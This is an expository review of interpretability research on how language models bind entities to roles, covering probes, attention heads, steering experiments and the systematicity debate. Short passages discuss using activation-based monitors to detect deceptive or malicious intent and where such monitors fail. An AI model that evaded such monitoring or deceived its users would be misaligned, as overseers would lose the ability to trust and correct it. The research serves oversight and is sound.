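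Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items of boxes S and R. The model is then asked what Box R contains. It could work out the new contents of all the boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could leave the original bindings unchanged and, when asked, replace Box R's binding ID with Box S's and retrieve the sock.

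The evidence favors the second account. Information about the sock traveled to the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, not through a revised vector for Box R. Pasting in the vector from the end of the swap sentence affected only the box in the question, whereas pasting in the one from the end of the question had a stronger and more consistent effect for every box.

In Gemma 2 9B, Oh and Demberg traced this behavior to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. With only those heads active, the model got 89% of the questions right, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. They also edited the queries in one group of heads, replacing one box's ID with another's. This switched the most-attended token to the other box's pair in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random edit. Editing the matching keys as well mostly cancelled the effect,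 as expected if the heads compare IDs. In two Llama models, the information was mainly in the keys and the edits did not cancel, so models can use different mechanisms for the same strategy. All of these tests involved simple swaps of single-word objects.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used seven boxes and instructions to put in, remove and move objects. They trained linear probes on the vector of the last token in CodeLlama 13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model gathers what it needs about a box when the question names it, and doesn't keep an up-to-date list of the rest. It also doesn't work through the changes in order, since the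 box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers than its final contents.

The model handles removal crudely, by marking the removed object with a tag that lowers its chance of becoming the answer. The tag that affects the answer is attached to the object's token, not to the combination of object and box. A probe could read a more specific signal at the box's token, but erasing that signal did not bring the object back. Marking the object alone is enough in the original test set because each object occurs only once, so Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which it is not enough. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

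| What happens in the text | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box, then puts it into another | 62% | 1% |

The first two rows show the old kind of crosstalk. The model attaches "removed" to the hat alone, when it should apply to the hat in a particular box. Erasing the tag at the single most effective layer repaired 59% to 74% of these errors.

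Updates can also fail because the old binding is still there. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this stale binding in *When Context Changes*. They assigned a variable one value after another and asked for the latest. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 331 were earlier values of the same variable. In longer dialogues about people's preferences, a probe on the model's final layer gave the correct current value an average probability of 85% even when the model answered with an outdated one. In those failures, the model's attention was also weighted more toward the old values than when it answered correctly.

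Because attention uses softmax, several old values can together outweigh the current one even when each scores lower. Suppose the current value scores 1 point higher than each old value. Softmax gives it 73% of the weight if there is one old value, but only 48% if there are three. Guo and colleagues make this argument with a simplified one-layer transformer. They also found that shifting attention toward the current value corrected most such errors in several model families without retraining.

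*Lost with a Map* (2026) reports that, in eight models, probes read both the old and the new value with 87% to 94% accuracy at the places where the dialogue mentions them. At the point of decision, however, a probe did little better than chance at identifying which value currently applied. The models' own answers still improved with size. A probe may therefore fail because it is applied in the wrong place or designed for the wrong format, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

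Larger models tolerate many more updates. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests with 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly. Long chains of dependent changes were much harder. Given warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations each, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Nine of Opus's other attempts ran out of space. Both models, since replaced by newer ones, answered all 40 correctly when the text stated the final situation.

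## Tests for agent and patient codes in language models

Dai and colleagues found a grid of people and relations in language models, but this doesn't show whether a model also has a general code for agents. Such a code would mark the doctor in "the doctor treated the nurse" in the same way as the driver in "the passenger was greeted by the driver". The alternative is the scheme Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked, which has a separate feature for each word as agent, such as doctor-as-agent and nurse-as-agent. Either kind of model could answer "Who treated someone?" correctly, so researchers have to examine the model's activations.

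### How to tell a general code from a reduplicated one

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to separate agents from patients, using only sentences about doctors and nurses. If the model has separate units for doctor-as-agent, doctor-as-patient, nurse-as-agent and nurse-as-patient, the probe can classify these nouns perfectly by giving the agent units positive weights and the patient units negative ones. But a sentence about a driver activates none of these units, so the probe performs at chance. If the model instead adds the same agent vector to every noun in the agent role, the probe can learn that vector, and it will work for the driver too. Accuracy on doctors and nurses is perfect either way, so the researcher has to test the probe on new nouns to distinguish the two codes.

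A probe's success on new nouns is good evidence against reduplication, but its failure is weaker evidence for it. With a tensor product code, a linear probe trained on "doctor" and "nurse" responds to "driver" only to the extent that its vector is similar to theirs. If the vectors are orthogonal, the probe fails completely, even though a single rule generates every binding. To read the role of any filler from such a code, a probe must be able to multiply activations together.

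The probe must also not succeed by a shortcut. In active sentences the agent comes first, so a probe that merely detects first nouns would look like an agent detector. Passives remove that shortcut but add another, because the word "by" marks the agent. A balanced set has four sentences for each pair of people:

- The doctor treated the lawyer.
- The lawyer was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
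- The lawyer treated the doctor.

The doctor is the agent in the first two sentences and the patient in the last two. Each pair has one active and one passive sentence, and the doctor comes first in one and second in the other, so neither position nor voice alone predicts the role. No weighted sum of the two predicts it either, just as no weighted sum could pick out the two couples in Smolensky's table. If a linear probe on a whole sentence's vector succeeds here, the network must already have combined word order with voice.

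A probe can also learn part of the task itself. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured how much. They trained four transformers of 0.4 to 57 million parameters to predict Wikipedia text. They then froze the layers and trained a simple probe, along with the tokens' starting vectors, to mark the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" On a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct words, the probe scored 36 to 45 on the trained transformers and 24 to 26 on transformers whose layers were still random. Learning to predict text had therefore contributed 12 to 19 points. Training the whole network on the task raised the scores to between 45 and 66.

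Even a probe that passes all of these tests shows only that information is present. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two principles that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. According to the first, a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, for instance by occurring when cats are present. According to the second, it represents cats if the system uses it to drive further processing and behavior directed at cats. Probes test for information, so an intervention is needed to test for use. Chalmers thinks a complete theory will probably need both principles.

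For agent codes, the intervention has to change which noun the model treats as the agent. If a researcher edits the vectors for "The doctor treated the lawyer" and the model then answers "the lawyer" when asked who treated someone, the edit may only have made "lawyer" a more likely answer to any question. The edit should also be selective. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) replaces one subject or object in two-clause sentences like "The doctor treated the lawyer, and the driver paid the student". It counts the subjects of the two clauses as different roles, for six roles in all. Such an edit also tests for crosstalk, since changing one clause should not affect the other.

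Griffiths and Musolesi switched off neurons that responded selectively to one role. Switching off the agent neurons harmed their small models. In the larger models, such neurons interfered with the task, and role information was spread over more units. A neuron can therefore respond selectively to agents without the model relying on it.

### Sentence similarity in four older models

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, asked whether learning to predict words is enough to give a model human-like representations of roles. They tested BERT and GPT-2 Small, which each have a little over 100 million parameters, Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). None had been further trained on human preferences.

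The first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Denning and colleagues wrote four variants of each and measured how similar each variant's vector was to the original's. They took the vector from a single token that can draw on the whole sentence, which was the final period in every model except BERT. They also asked 120 people to rate pairs of sentences for similarity from 1 to 100 and kept the answers of 117.

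| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Who saves whom | Similarity rank in all four models | Similarity rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | 1 | Joint 3 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2 | Joint 1 |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3 | Joint 1 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | 4 | Joint 3 |

The critical comparison, in the first two rows, shows that reversing the roles changed the models' vector less than turning the sentence into a passive with the same meaning. People judged the reversed sentence to be less similar to the original than the passive was, and no more similar than the variant that differed in roles, voice and words. The models' ranking also depends on vocabulary, since the two variants that reuse the original words rank above the two with synonyms.

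This shows that roles make up a small part of the models' sentence vectors, but a small part can be enough to encode them. Llama 2's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and a few dozen of them could record the agent perfectly while hardly affecting the overall similarity. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the participants were answering a question about similarity and the models were given no question.

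In the second experiment, Denning and colleagues therefore searched for role information in any subset of the units. They wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences about one person giving something to another. Each set expressed the two possible assignments of giver and recipient in 12 grammatical structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". With so many structures, a classifier can't succeed by a simple trick, such as checking whether two sentences have their nouns in opposite orders and only one contains "by".

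They then trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient or the reverse. They trained each classifier on ten sentence structures and tested it on the remaining two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Many classifiers did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but most stayed below 60%. The best, on the fifth layer of GPT-2, averaged about 63%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the held-out pair, and in nearly 35% of cases it did no better than chance. It relied on cues that worked for some pairs of structures but led to errors on others.

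The attention heads gave a different result. Denning and colleagues could run this test only on BERT, in which a token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they trained the same kind of classifier on ten numbers per sentence, which measured how strongly the content words attended to one another. The best head reached 79% accuracy, which barely changed with the number of grammatical differences between the two sentences. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, and the recipient attended more to the giver than the giver did to the recipient. This pattern held in most of the structures, regardless of the giver's position in the sentence.

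BERT therefore computes roles in some of its heads, although they have little effect on its overall sentence vectors. Denning and colleagues note that they looked for a linear code in one token's vector and that other tokens might hold more. They didn't test whether BERT's predictions depend on these heads. Their classifiers also had to generalize only to new structures, with the same 50 sets of people and objects in training and testing, so even the 79% doesn't rule out patterns specific to particular nouns.

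### Larger models, and nouns the probe hasn't seen

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested three larger models: Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 3 12B and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four grammatical constructions, including passives and relative clauses. They wrote 50 balanced families of four sentences for each combination of pair and construction, 2,400 sentences in total.

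When the same pairs appeared in training and testing, a linear probe on the residual stream at the end of the sentence identified the role of the target person, such as the doctor, with 0.975 to 0.989 accuracy. Word order or voice alone would give 0.5, so these models have combined the two by the last token. But a reduplicated code would produce the same accuracy, because a probe trained on doctors and nurses in both roles needs only features specific to doctors and nurses.

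Dawlah and colleagues therefore also trained probes on two of the pairs and tested them on the third. At the end of the sentence, accuracy fell to about 0.28. A reduplicated code would have left the probes guessing, with accuracy near 0.5, but their answers were reliably wrong. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this inversion to the probing setup because it appeared in every part of the activations they examined.

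Transfer may fail partly because of what the label means at that position. The last vector of a sentence concerns both people, so "agent" there means "the doctor, rather than the nurse, did it". The training data doesn't indicate whether the driver or the passenger corresponds to the doctor. Transfer could therefore fail even in a model with a perfectly general agent code, although this doesn't explain why the failure is so lopsided.

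Probing the vector of the target person's own token is a better test, since the label there refers to that token. These probes identified the roles of people from an unseen pair with an accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644, above chance in all three models. This is the most direct evidence in the study for a code that different fillers share, which Dawlah and colleagues describe as a general role axis.

These scores are better than they look, because a perfect score was impossible. The three models process text from left to right, so their vector for "doctor" is identical in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", which differ only after that word. Any probe will therefore be right about one sentence and wrong about the other. A probe can beat chance only when the doctor comes second, so the highest possible accuracy for this family of sentences is 0.75.

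However, this also allows a shortcut. When the doctor comes second in the family, "doctor" follows "treated by the" if the doctor is the agent and "treated the" if the doctor is the patient. A probe that detected a preceding "by" would reach 0.75 on nouns it had never seen, even if the model had no code for agents. Training the probe on active and passive sentences and testing it on constructions in which the agent comes second without "by", such as "the lawyer whom the doctor treated", would help rule this out.

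The two studies seem to disagree, since Denning and colleagues found little role information in the sentence vectors and Dawlah and colleagues decoded it almost perfectly. Some of the difference may come from the second study's newer, larger models. The tests also differed. A similarity score reflects everything in a vector, whereas a probe can be trained to ignore whatever is irrelevant to roles. Denning and colleagues' classifiers also had to compare sentences in unfamiliar structures, while Dawlah and colleagues' best-performing probes were trained and tested on the same nouns.

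Both studies found that accuracy drops when the test material is new in some respect. It became erratic when Denning and colleagues left out structures and fell sharply when Dawlah and colleagues left out nouns. A test for a fully general agent code requires leaving out both at once, which neither study did. Frankland and Greene's brain classifiers had to generalize to new verbs, which is a third kind of novelty.

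### Roles in the "verbalizable workspace"

Dawlah and colleagues were mainly interested in the part of the residual stream that a model can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had looked for this part in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the residual stream such that moving the stream along it makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce that token at once or later. They then approximated the stream at a given moment as a sum of a few such directions, typically no more than 25. Each direction belongs to a word, so the sum can be read as a short list of words.

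When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, for example, "Soccer" appeared in the list of words matched to the model's internal activity before it answered. Replacing the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". In more systematic tests, only about 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's full vector for a concept lay in the part that matches a list of words. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else. Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe holds consciously accessible thoughts in the brain, but they do not claim that the models have subjective experience.

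The word lists could help people monitor a model for bad intentions. In a model disposed to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". But the lists are unordered, like the pool of concepts in Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a sentence about a model deceiving its user contains the same concepts as one about a user deceiving the model, so a monitor that doesn't identify who is deceiving whom can't separate a dangerous model from one that has noticed a dangerous user.

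Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether the workspace also records roles. Dawlah and colleagues took the 16 strongest word directions for each sentence and trained probes on only that part of the stream. They compared this part with the rest of the stream and with a random 16-dimensional slice. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three models.

| Part of the activations | Same pairs, end of sentence | Unseen pair, person's own token |
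|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.975–0.989 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Everything except the workspace | 0.949–0.984 | 0.603–0.626 |
| Random slice of 16 dimensions | 0.589–0.643 | 0.575–0.713 |
| Workspace | 0.573–0.587 | 0.510–0.524 |

Removing the workspace barely lowers the probe's accuracy, and the workspace alone contains less role information than a random slice of similar size. On the two Gemma models the gap is under two percentage points at the end of the sentence, so it is safer to conclude only that the workspace is no better than random. Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that can multiply activations, in case the workspace holds a product code like Smolensky's, and these did no better.

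The random slice did surprisingly well on unseen pairs, and in Qwen it scored 0.713 against the full stream's 0.594. One possible reason is that a probe with thousands of dimensions can learn details specific to the training nouns, whereas one with 16 dimensions has to rely on the strongest and most widespread signals. If so, the signal that transfers is spread broadly over the residual stream, whether it marks agents or only the word "by".

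### Pushing a model toward another agent

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They asked the models "Who treated someone?" after each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The log-odds in the table are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so a positive number means the model favors "doctor".

| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log-odds |
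|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | 0.994 | 0.0002 | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | 0.995 | 0.0002 | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

The model is right in all four cases but much less certain when the doctor is the patient. The average is 8.56 for the first two sentences and −1.69 for the last two, a gap of 10.25.

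They then looked for a direction in the residual stream that raises the log-odds, and pushed the stream along it. In Gemma 3 12B, a push toward "agent" raised the log-odds by 0.94, a push the opposite way lowered them by 0.99, and a push in a random direction had almost no effect. These results do not by themselves show that the direction encodes agency.

But the push could be acting on the answer and not on the role. If it adds 1 to the log-odds in all four sentences, the gap stays at 10.25, and the model has only become more likely to answer "doctor", whoever did the treating. If the push makes the model treat the doctor as the agent, it should mainly affect the last two sentences, since the doctor is already the agent in the first two, and the gap should narrow. A push in the opposite direction should also narrow the gap, because it would mainly affect the first two sentences.

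The gap didn't narrow in any of the three models. The strongest push in Gemma 3 27B widened it slightly, by 0.18. A control push, along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef, widened it by 0.22. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the direction affects what the models report about roles, but they found no sign that it affects the binding itself.

This conclusion depends on the edits being strong enough to change a binding, and they failed a check of their strength. Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the workspace directions for two people, such as the doctor and the nurse, which should have made the model name the other person more often. They had required the probability to change by at least 0.05, but it changed by only 0.0001 to 0.0048. Gurnee and colleagues had made similar exchanges with large effects, but at every token position, whereas Dawlah and colleagues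 edited one position in one layer. The steering result could therefore mean either that the direction has nothing to do with binding or that the edit was too weak to affect it. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest patching in activations from the sentence with reversed roles as a better benchmark.

Another test measured how well models could still identify who acted after the ten most active word directions at the person's token were erased. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy fell from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on a control question about which person fits a professional description stayed at 0.920. Erasing ten random directions barely impaired binding. The effect recurred with three versions of the method for finding word directions.

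Qwen showed no comparable damage. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on roles fell from 0.883 to 0.736, but accuracy on the control question also fell, so Dawlah and colleagues don't count this as damage specific to binding. Gemma 3 27B was the larger Gemma model and the only one of the three with instruction tuning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning.

Erasing the workspace harms binding even though almost no role information can be decoded from it. The model may need something in the workspace at the word "doctor" to work out who treated whom, and then write the answer elsewhere in the stream. Probes decoded roles almost perfectly from everything outside the workspace, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

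### Recovering whole propositions

The way the word lists are built leaves out bindings, so another approach is to look for the bindings directly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to recover statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos) from the activations of Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described two people and gave each person's country, job and favorite food.

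Feng and colleagues trained one probe each for names, countries, jobs and foods, because a separate probe for every possible statement would require one for each combination. To match names with their attributes, they used the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt had discovered. They changed the IDs of two people and their countries so that the model could only guess who lived where, then searched for small changes to the vectors that would restore the correct answers. The directions they found span a subspace of about 50 dimensions, out of the model's 5,120. Swapping two people's values in this subspace also swapped their countries. This worked in texts with three people, even though the search had used only two.

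Within these dimensions, the vectors for "Alice" and "Laos" are similar if the text says that Alice lives in Laos. For each country in a text, the method picks the name with the most similar vector. It recovered all six statements in 97% of texts built from a simple template and in 55% of short stories with the same content. When asked directly, the model gave all six correctly for 93% of the stories. Most of the method's errors were small, since the recovered and correct sets of statements overlapped by 90% on average.

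The probes were most useful when the model's answers were unreliable. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave a fully correct set of statements for only 7% of the template texts, while the probes still got 98% right. In another test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers then had no overlap with the facts, but the probes' statements had an average overlap of 68%, so the model still encoded most of what the texts said.

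Feng and colleagues also tested for gender bias, using texts that stated people's jobs and genders, sometimes against the stereotype. The answers to direct questions and the probes were both biased, the probes less so. Dai and colleagues later used the same kind of test to compare this method with their grid of people and relations. They too found that direct questions worked much less well when the text contradicted the stereotype, and that Feng and colleagues' method was more robust.

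Feng and colleagues' method uses a symmetric measure of binding, so Alice is as strongly bound to Laos as Laos is to Alice. It can still match people with countries because the type of each word determines its role. A country in a text must be where somebody lives, and a food must be what somebody eats. In "Alice deceives Bob", both fillers are names, so a symmetric measure could show that the two belong together but not which of them is the deceiver. Feng and colleagues say that future work would have to add role-filler binding, and they cite Smolensky's 1990 paper as the model for it.

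Chalmers discusses this method as one of the few that recover propositions instead of concepts. He argues that a list of concepts is not enough to understand an AI system, because *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". His example involves negation, and the two sentences about deception show that the same problem arises with roles.

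His long-term goal is thought logging, an automatic record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely as it works. For a chess program, a log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Thought logging requires a method that can find propositions nobody anticipated, whereas a probe finds only what its designer trained it to find.

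The sparse autoencoder, the most open-ended method Chalmers discusses, has the opposite weakness. It is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment. The largest one in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only around 100 active at a time. Nobody had to choose the features in advance, and many of them match recognizable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But Chalmers considers it out of the question that every proposition has its own feature, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

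Chalmers suggests combining the two approaches, using an autoencoder to supply the concepts and binding probes to join them, and says there is a long way to go. Feng and colleagues used texts about a small, closed world in which they knew every fact, and training probes is much harder when nobody knows the truth. Such probes also recover what a system takes to be true, and Chalmers doubts that they extend easily to goals. A monitor for deception would have to identify who is deceiving whom and whether the model intends the deception, suspects it or is merely reading about it.

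## Whether role codes learned in training work for new fillers

If a network has unrelated codes for John as agent and John as patient, nothing it learns about him in one role should help it with the other. To test this, researchers have to control the training, for instance by including John only as an agent and then testing the network on sentences where he is the patient. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that researchers don't know what a large language model encountered in training, so they can't tell whether a role is new for a word. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller networks trained from scratch.

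### New combinations and new roles

McClelland and Kawamoto's *Mechanisms of Sentence Processing* (1986) describes a network that assigns roles to the nouns in sentences such as "The boy broke the window with the hammer". It has separate groups of input units for the verb, the subject, the object and the noun after "with", and separate groups of output units for the agent, the patient, the instrument and the modifier (the role of the sauce in "The boy ate the pasta with the sauce"). The network represents each word as a pattern of features such as human, male, soft and fragile, and every input unit has its own connection to every output unit.

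McClelland and Kawamoto trained the network with 50 passes through 152 sentences, eight from each of 19 types. They then tested it on all 12 sentences in which one of four people hits another. Only word order shows who does the hitting in these sentences, and the network assigned the roles correctly every time. One of the 12, "The boy hit the girl", had not been in the training set.

This result doesn't show transfer across roles. Other training sentences had the boy hitting something and somebody hitting the girl, so only the combination was new. The codes for "boy" and "girl" also differ only in gender, so what the network learned about the boy as agent transferred to the girl in the same role. The connections from "boy" as subject are separate from those from "boy" as object, so training one set leaves the other unchanged.

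The network's code for a filler also depended on the filler's role. Every ball in the training vocabulary was soft, but for "The ball broke the vase" the instrument units represented a hard ball, because all the other things that broke objects were hard. McClelland and Kawamoto considered this a sensible shading of meaning, and perhaps it is, but it violates Holyoak and Hummel's requirement of independence.

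In 1994 Hadley separated these cases by defining three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to sort present-day tests:

| Level | What the network can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Familiar words in new combinations, if each word has already occurred in the same position | "Mary loves John", after "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" |
| Quasi | The same, including sentences with embedded clauses | "Jim knows that Mary loves John", if simple sentences have already had each word in its position |
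| Strong | Words in positions they have never occupied, in simple and embedded sentences | "John loves Mary", after training with Mary only as a subject |

Hadley reviewed several well-known networks, including McClelland and Kawamoto's, Smolensky's tensor products and the network that Chalmers trained to form passives, and found that none had demonstrated strong systematicity. Because of how the researchers sampled the training sentences, every word had probably occurred in every position open to it.

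### Why separate units don't transfer

Hadley's finding left open whether these networks couldn't handle new roles or whether nobody had tried. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?* (1998), Phillips analyzed a feedforward network, in which activation passes from an input layer through a middle layer to an output layer. The network must reproduce a pair such as (John, Mary). It has one input unit and one output unit for each word in each position, which is the arrangement of Mary-subject and Mary-object units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized.

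If Mary occurs in training only as a subject, the output unit for Mary as an object has to stay off in every training example. The examples contain no information about when it should switch on, so the network would reproduce (John, Mary) correctly only if its starting weights happened to allow it. Adding units or examples doesn't help as long as Mary never occurs as an object.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued more generally, in 1998 and in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), that standard training treats each unit independently. In backpropagation, the usual training method, a weight changes in proportion to the error at the receiving unit multiplied by the activation of the sending unit, so it doesn't change when the sending unit is off. An input unit for a word that never occurs in training therefore keeps its random starting weights, whatever the network learns about other words. Phillips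 (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, reports that Marcus set a stricter test than Hadley's by requiring the network to handle words that occurred nowhere in training. Marcus found that feedforward and simple recurrent networks with one unit per word can't pass it.

Recurrent networks looked more promising. They read one word at a time through the same input units and keep a copy of their middle layer as a memory, so "Mary" uses the same input weights in either position. Phillips trained such a network on pairs of names, with five names in the first position but only four of them in the second. When the task was to repeat each pair in order, a network trained on 200 pairs, drawn at random from the 20 possible ones, performed perfectly with the fifth name in second position. With 50 training pairs, it got 76% right on a lenient measure and 36% on a strict one.

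He then changed the task so that, after reading a pair, the network answered a question about either the first name or the second. With 20 units in the middle layer, it learned the 40 training examples perfectly in all ten runs. But it never answered correctly when the answer was the fifth name in its new position.

The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the input that the unit for "Mary" gets from the two questions, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the input it gets from the memory of Mary in first or second place. The unit should switch on for *q*₁ + *m*₁ and *q*₂ + *m*₂ and stay off for *q*₁ + *m*₂ and *q*₂ + *m*₁. But

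(*q*₁ + *m*₁) + (*q*₂ + *m*₂) = (*q*₁ + *m*₂) + (*q*₂ + *m*₁)

so no threshold can separate the first pair of sums from the second, the same obstacle as with the two couples in Smolensky's table. The network needs at least two units in the middle layer, one that detects Mary in first place when the question is about first place, and another that does the same for second place. In other words, it has to develop role-specific features, and the one for Mary in second place gets no training if she never occurs there.

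### Whether similar codes are enough

All of this assumes one unit per word. If John and Mary have similar distributed codes, training on one also changes weights that the other uses. In 1994 Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder used this idea to build a network that transformed logical formulas containing a symbol it had never encountered. Phillips objected that the new symbol shared a feature with all the others of its type, so the designers had supplied the similarity that the network was supposed to learn.

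Phillips also worked out how far a network can generalize from similarity. In his example, people hear that John painted the chair red and answer a question about the chair's color. Suppose a network represents colors with *n* units and the rest of the sentence with *m* units. A simple linear network then has *n* × (*m* + *n*) weights, and that many suitable examples are enough to set them all. With three color units and five others, 24 examples would teach it to answer correctly for any color, however many there are.

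But people also answer correctly if John painted the chair mango, a word they know as a fruit, or even *aka*, without knowing that this is Japanese for red. If these words activate units outside the three for color, the 24 examples have not trained the weights needed to answer. The familiar letters in *aka* don't solve the problem, because the same question arises about new combinations of letters. People's answers depend only on where the word stands in the sentence, and a network that relies on resemblance between fillers cannot learn that.

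### Learning from many small languages

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a standard transformer to work out new miniature languages from a few examples, rather than training it on a single language. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes the method and results in detail.

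Each language has four made-up words for colored discs and three function words. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network receives the examples and a query as one string and must produce the discs the query describes. Its weights don't change after training, so it has to work out each test language from that string alone. People did the same task without any such training. GPT-4 got 58% right on it.

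In each test language, one color word appears only on its own in the examples, and the query combines it with function words. The word's role is therefore new within that language, but not in Hadley's sense, because the same made-up words filled every kind of role in the training languages. Marcus's test can't be run on this network, because it has no vector for an additional word and no way to learn one after training.

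Lake and Baroni had called one version of their network perfectly systematic. Using their code, Goodale and Mascarenhas gave that version 100 randomly generated queries of the kind it had been trained to handle, and ran each query with every possible assignment of words to colors. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

They looked closely at one failure. Suppose "green" is the color word that has occurred only on its own, and "red" is a familiar one. "Surround" puts the first color on both sides of the second, "thrice" repeats a color three times, and "after" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Red surround green after green thrice" should therefore produce green, green, green, red, green, red. The network did well on "green surround green after green thrice", but with red in the first slot it was right for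 only 46% of the assignments, or 70% if outputs that fit a different grouping of the words also count. Shuffling the order of the examples raised these figures to 64% and 86%, although the order carries no information about the language.

Accuracy also depended on which color was new. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62% of the time when the new color was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow. This is a failure of binding, because a rule that applies to any filler should work equally well for every filler.

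The training rules produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn a rule that repeats a color nine times or produces it only once. It failed even to copy an answer of a length outside that range when the answer was already in its examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any four-disc rules, it could not reliably repeat a color four times, although it had trained on both shorter and longer rules. These failures may have more to do with counting and output length than with roles, so they are weaker evidence about binding than the query with red and green.

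Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined another version of the network and found a different weakness in the evidence. If we ignore which word stood for which color or rule, 179 of the 200 validation languages had a combination of rules that also occurred among the 100,000 training languages. The network could therefore score well by memorizing combinations of rules. Even so, when they ran each query ten times, it got only 41%, 52% and 54% right on its three worst languages. In the worst one, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

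Neither critique includes new tests on people. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to have no trouble repeating something four times after practice with three and five, and they are probably right. How well people would do on the longer queries is harder to predict.

### Systematic behavior and systematic representations

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that a perfect score would not have met the challenge. A population's language might have exactly four sentences: "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A network could store them as a list, which is probably the most efficient way to handle so small a language, and its behavior would be perfectly systematic. But the list wouldn't explain why everybody has all four sentences and nobody has only three, whereas two names, a verb and a rule for combining them would.

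Aizawa's grammar, in which only "John" can be an agent, shows that a symbolic system can also have gaps in systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a grammar needs an extra distinction between kinds of names, so it is more complex than one without gaps. They say the simplest symbolic system is systematic by default, while making a network systematic takes considerable mathematical ingenuity. Their explanation relies on simplicity, and it does not explain why evolution or learning should have favored the simple grammar.

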